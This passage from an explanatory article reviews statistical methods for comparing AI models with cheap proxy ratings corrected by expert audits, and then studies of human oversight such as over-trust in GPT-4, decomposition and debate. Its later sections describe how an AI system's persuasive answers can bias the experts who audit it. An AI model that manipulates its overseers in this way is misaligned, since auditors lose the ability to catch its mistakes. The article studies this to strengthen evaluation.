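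The intervals are very wide. With π_min = 0.1, a single audit can change the sum of corrected scores by as much as 10, so the margin for the residuals is about 20 times the margin for the proxy scores. In a typical run, A and B would each need about 6.4 million crowd ratings and 640,000 audits before their intervals separated. The January version based the margin on the residuals observed so far, and would need about 160,000 ratings and 16,000 audits per model for the same test. The March and November versions use the worst case instead.

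Experts often take days to return their verdicts. Ao and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds despite such delays if the team widens each interval by P/(π_min·n), where P is the number of audits still outstanding. The extra margin matters when candidates are close. With 20 audits outstanding, 5,000 ratings and π_min = 0.1, it is 0.04, as large as the gap between A and B.

### What the experiments found

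In simulations with four arms of true quality 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, concentrating audits where residuals varied most cut the total cost to 809 units, about half the 1,552 needed when auditing 10% of cases at random. These costs are probably too low to achieve the full guarantee. Even if all 809 units had been spent on proxy scores for the best two arms, the published intervals would normally have been too wide to separate them.

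The simulations also included a rule that never used audits. It picked the best arm 0% of the time, which Ao and colleagues attribute to the judge's bias. But the simulated bias was 0.1 for all four arms, which can't change their order, so it doesn't explain the failure. Their proof is much better evidence than this simulation result that audits are necessary.

The March extension added tests on real text, with a language model as the judge and existing human labels or simulated outcomes as the audits.

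| Task | Arms | Most cases per run | Audit rate | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the priority of support tickets | 3 | 200 | 10% | 40 out of 40 |
| MT-Bench conversations | 6 | 200 | 5% | 20% |
| MT-Bench conversations | 6 | 200 | 50% | 45% |
| Designing a support queue | 6 | 500 | 6% | 75% |
| Designing a support queue | 6 | 500 | 50% | 85% |

(In the queue test, two arms tied for best and either counted as correct.)

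The paper's abstract reports the ticket result as 40 correct selections in 40 trials with 90% lower audit cost. The problem was easy, since the best of the three arms led by 0.17. Each arm was a model with its own prompt. The arms were about equally accurate, and most of the difference between their scores came from a penalty for long outputs. The judge's prompt also included the correct priority, which a team wouldn't have for an unaudited ticket. The reported scores need some caution too, because the lowest, 0.284, implies about 340 tokens per answer for a prompt with a limit of 200.

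The 90% saving compared with auditing every case follows from the decision to audit 10% of them. It doesn't show how many audits a team needs for a reliable choice. Ao and colleagues write that the gap was large enough for the confidence sequences to separate the arms within 200 cases, but by their formula, even an arm that received all 200 would still have a margin of more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 correct choices therefore show that the corrected averages put the arms in the right order, but not that PP-LUCB could stop with its guarantee.

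The harder tasks are a better guide to what to expect. On MT-Bench, no run met the stopping condition, and even auditing half the cases identified the best model less than half the time. In the queue test, the best arms led the next ones by only about 0.015, and every run continued to the limit of 500 cases.

### What the November revision adds

The main addition in November is the *shared reference*, a single purchased label that can be used to score several arms. If two systems assign a customer's message to a category, the correct category shows whether each was right. If a score costs 1 and a reference costs 20, evaluating two systems on the same message costs 22, while evaluating them on separate messages costs 42. Ao and colleagues use a linear program to calculate the cheapest mix of evaluations and references, and their algorithm's cost approaches this minimum as δ goes to zero.

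That algorithm needs a finite list of probability models that includes the true one. In one simulation, shifting some success probabilities by 0.025 made it choose the wrong arm in 433 of 1,000 runs, although the best arm stayed the same. Another rule, which compares arms directly and doesn't need such a list, made one mistake in 90,000 runs. It bought a reference for every case at 10 units each, and its average cost was about 221,000 units.

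A test on BANKING77, a dataset of banking questions, shows how shared references can save money. Four combinations of model and prompt each classified the same 385 questions, and the aim was to pick one whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. All four gave the same answer to 338 questions, so labeling those couldn't affect the comparison.

| How the team chose questions to label | Labels needed | Total cost |
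|---|---|---|
| At random from all 385 | 222 | 237 |
| At random from the 47 with disagreement | 28 | 43 |
| Adaptively from the 47 | 24 | 39 |

Skipping the questions on which all the systems agreed reduced the cost by 82%, and adaptive selection cut the remaining cost by 9%. Most of the saving therefore came from a step that doesn't require an elaborate algorithm.

The new MT-Bench test used human preferences between pairs of responses, so one judgement couldn't score all six models. Using the automatic judge's scores to choose which human judgements to collect reduced the number needed by only 3%, from 1,133 to 1,098. A rule that assigned judgements by the variability of the residuals needed 1,539. It improved estimates that no longer affected the choice, while the rules that needed fewer judgements collected them for comparisons that were still unresolved.

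A new test also ran PP-LUCB itself on four arms with true quality between 0.50 and 0.70. The intervals stayed valid in all 1,000 runs, but no run had stopped after 2,000 rounds. The average interval width was 11, far too wide to be useful for quantities between 0 and 1. The apparent leader did improve: its average shortfall from the best arm fell from 0.069 after 100 rounds to 0.013 after 2,000. With a realistic budget, PP-LUCB can therefore give a good guess but not the promised level of confidence. The main text of the revision leaves out the 40 ticket trials.

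### Crowd workers as the proxy, experts as the audit

The correction also works when crowd workers, rather than a language model, provide the cheap rating F and experts provide Y. The savings depend on how often the two groups disagree and how much each costs.

Suppose the crowd and the experts disagree on 14% of answers from both A and B, as in the numbers above. The variance of one corrected score is then

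Var(Y) + (1/π − 1) × 0.14.

At an audit rate of 10%, this is about 1.5, which is seven times the variance of an expert's verdict alone. The following table shows what each plan needs for a 5% chance of misordering A and B. It assumes that the team knows the gap, looks at the results only once and uses separate prompts for each model.

| Plan | Crowd ratings per model | Audits per model | Total cost (rating 1, audit 20) |
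|---|---|---|---|
| Audits only | 0 | 735 | 29,400 |
| Audit 10% of the rated answers | 5,000 | 500 | 30,000 |
| Audit 30% of the rated answers | 1,840 | 552 | 25,800 |
| Unlimited free crowd ratings | no limit | 474 | 19,000 |

At these prices, auditing 10% of the answers costs slightly more than not using the crowd, and auditing 30% saves 12%. Crowd ratings would save more if experts cost hundreds of times as much as crowd workers.

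The last row shows why close models need many audits. With unlimited crowd ratings, the team would know B's apparent quality, 0.72, exactly, but only audits would help it estimate the residual. Individual residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so the average over 100 audits has a standard deviation of 0.037, nearly as large as the gap of 0.04 the team is trying to detect. The team has to estimate each model's residual with an error smaller than the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of audits needed, to about 1,900 for each model.

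Separating the weak models from A takes far fewer audits. With unlimited crowd ratings and the same rate of disagreement, C and A need about 76 audits each, D and A need 19 each, and E and A need 8 or 9 each.

The number of audits needed falls roughly in proportion to the rate at which the crowd and the experts disagree. If they disagreed on only 6% of answers, about 200 audits of each model would be enough. Under the November revision, the team can also replace F with a prediction of the expert's verdict, fitted to earlier audits. In the example, the prediction for A would be 0.90 after a crowd approval and 0.23 after a rejection, and the minimum would fall from 474 audits to about 400.

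The large saving on BANKING77 is harder to achieve with written answers. On BANKING77, one label giving the correct category was enough to score four systems, but an expert judging free-form answers usually has to read each one.

### What if the experts are wrong too?

All of this assumes that audits are right on average. Independent mistakes by experts are only noise, but if the experts share a bias a, so that their verdicts average θ + a, the corrected estimate converges to

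E[F] + E[Y − F] = E[Y] = θ + a.

The experts' full bias replaces the crowd's. In the running example, this can put B back ahead of A.

| Experts over-approve B by | Corrected quality of B | Crowd bias the audits appear to find | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.06 | A |
| 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.03 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.01 | B |
| 0.06 | 0.72 | 0 | B |

Audits therefore help as long as the experts' bias towards B, relative to A, is less than the gap of 0.04. If the experts share all of the crowd's bias, the two groups agree on average and the crowd looks unbiased. The same happens when neither group can see a security flaw. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that they treat audits as ground truth, and they leave experts' systematic preferences, such as for certain writing styles, to future research.

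An AI system may also influence the experts who judge it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check answers from a model they know is usually right. They gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each of two possible answers, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, researched the question online and gave a final estimate. After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

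These participants weren't specialists in law or surgery, so the result may not apply to a surgeon auditing answers about surgery. It is more relevant when the model knows more than the auditor, which becomes more likely as models improve. The participants also committed to an estimate before they saw the model's answer, so that precaution evidently isn't enough by itself.

In an audit, the proxy score can have a similar effect. Suppose experts can see the crowd's verdict and adopt it in a share s of the cases where they would otherwise disagree. The average residual for B shrinks from −0.06 to −0.06(1 − s), and B moves ahead of A once s exceeds two thirds. Hiding the crowd's verdict from the experts prevents this at no cost. But the experts have to see the answer itself, so a persuasive answer can still mislead both the crowd and the experts.

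### Can better judging procedures remove the experts' bias?

One approach is to help people judge. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, which suggested that helping could be simple. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On factual exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong.

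This suggests that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects a mistake by the model. It stops being useful as oversight once the model knows everything the person knows.

Another approach is *decomposition*, which splits a hard judgement into smaller questions that people can answer more reliably. Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this in their main experiment. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 whose answers, if researched properly, could show whether its argument was sound. They did no better overall than the other participants. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. GPT-4 also wrote the questions about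 its own argument, and it may be unable to identify that argument's weak points.

In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. The method depends on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones, and human biases are a major reason to doubt that this is always so. Recchia and colleagues tried a very simple version with 192 people, half of whom saw one argument for each answer before chatting with GPT-3.5.

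| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People with the model's help and an argument for each side | 73% |
| People with the model's help | 69% |

People who saw both arguments were no more accurate than the model alone. The experiment doesn't show how well longer debates work when each side can answer the other, and Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods. But comparison with the model alone is a useful test for any of these methods, because an audit procedure that does no better than accepting the model's answer can't correct the model's mistakes.

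Whether help from AI improves judgement seems to depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A team might therefore let experts use AI in areas where they still outperform it, and look for other kinds of audit elsewhere.

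Some audits don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a program against a thorough set of attacks or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. For other tasks, a team can measure how often the experts miss flaws by planting answers with known flaws among the ones they audit. If the experts catch 60 out of 60 planted flaws, the team can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of flaws of that kind. The result doesn't extend to other kinds of flaw, so the team would have to plant each kind it is worried about.
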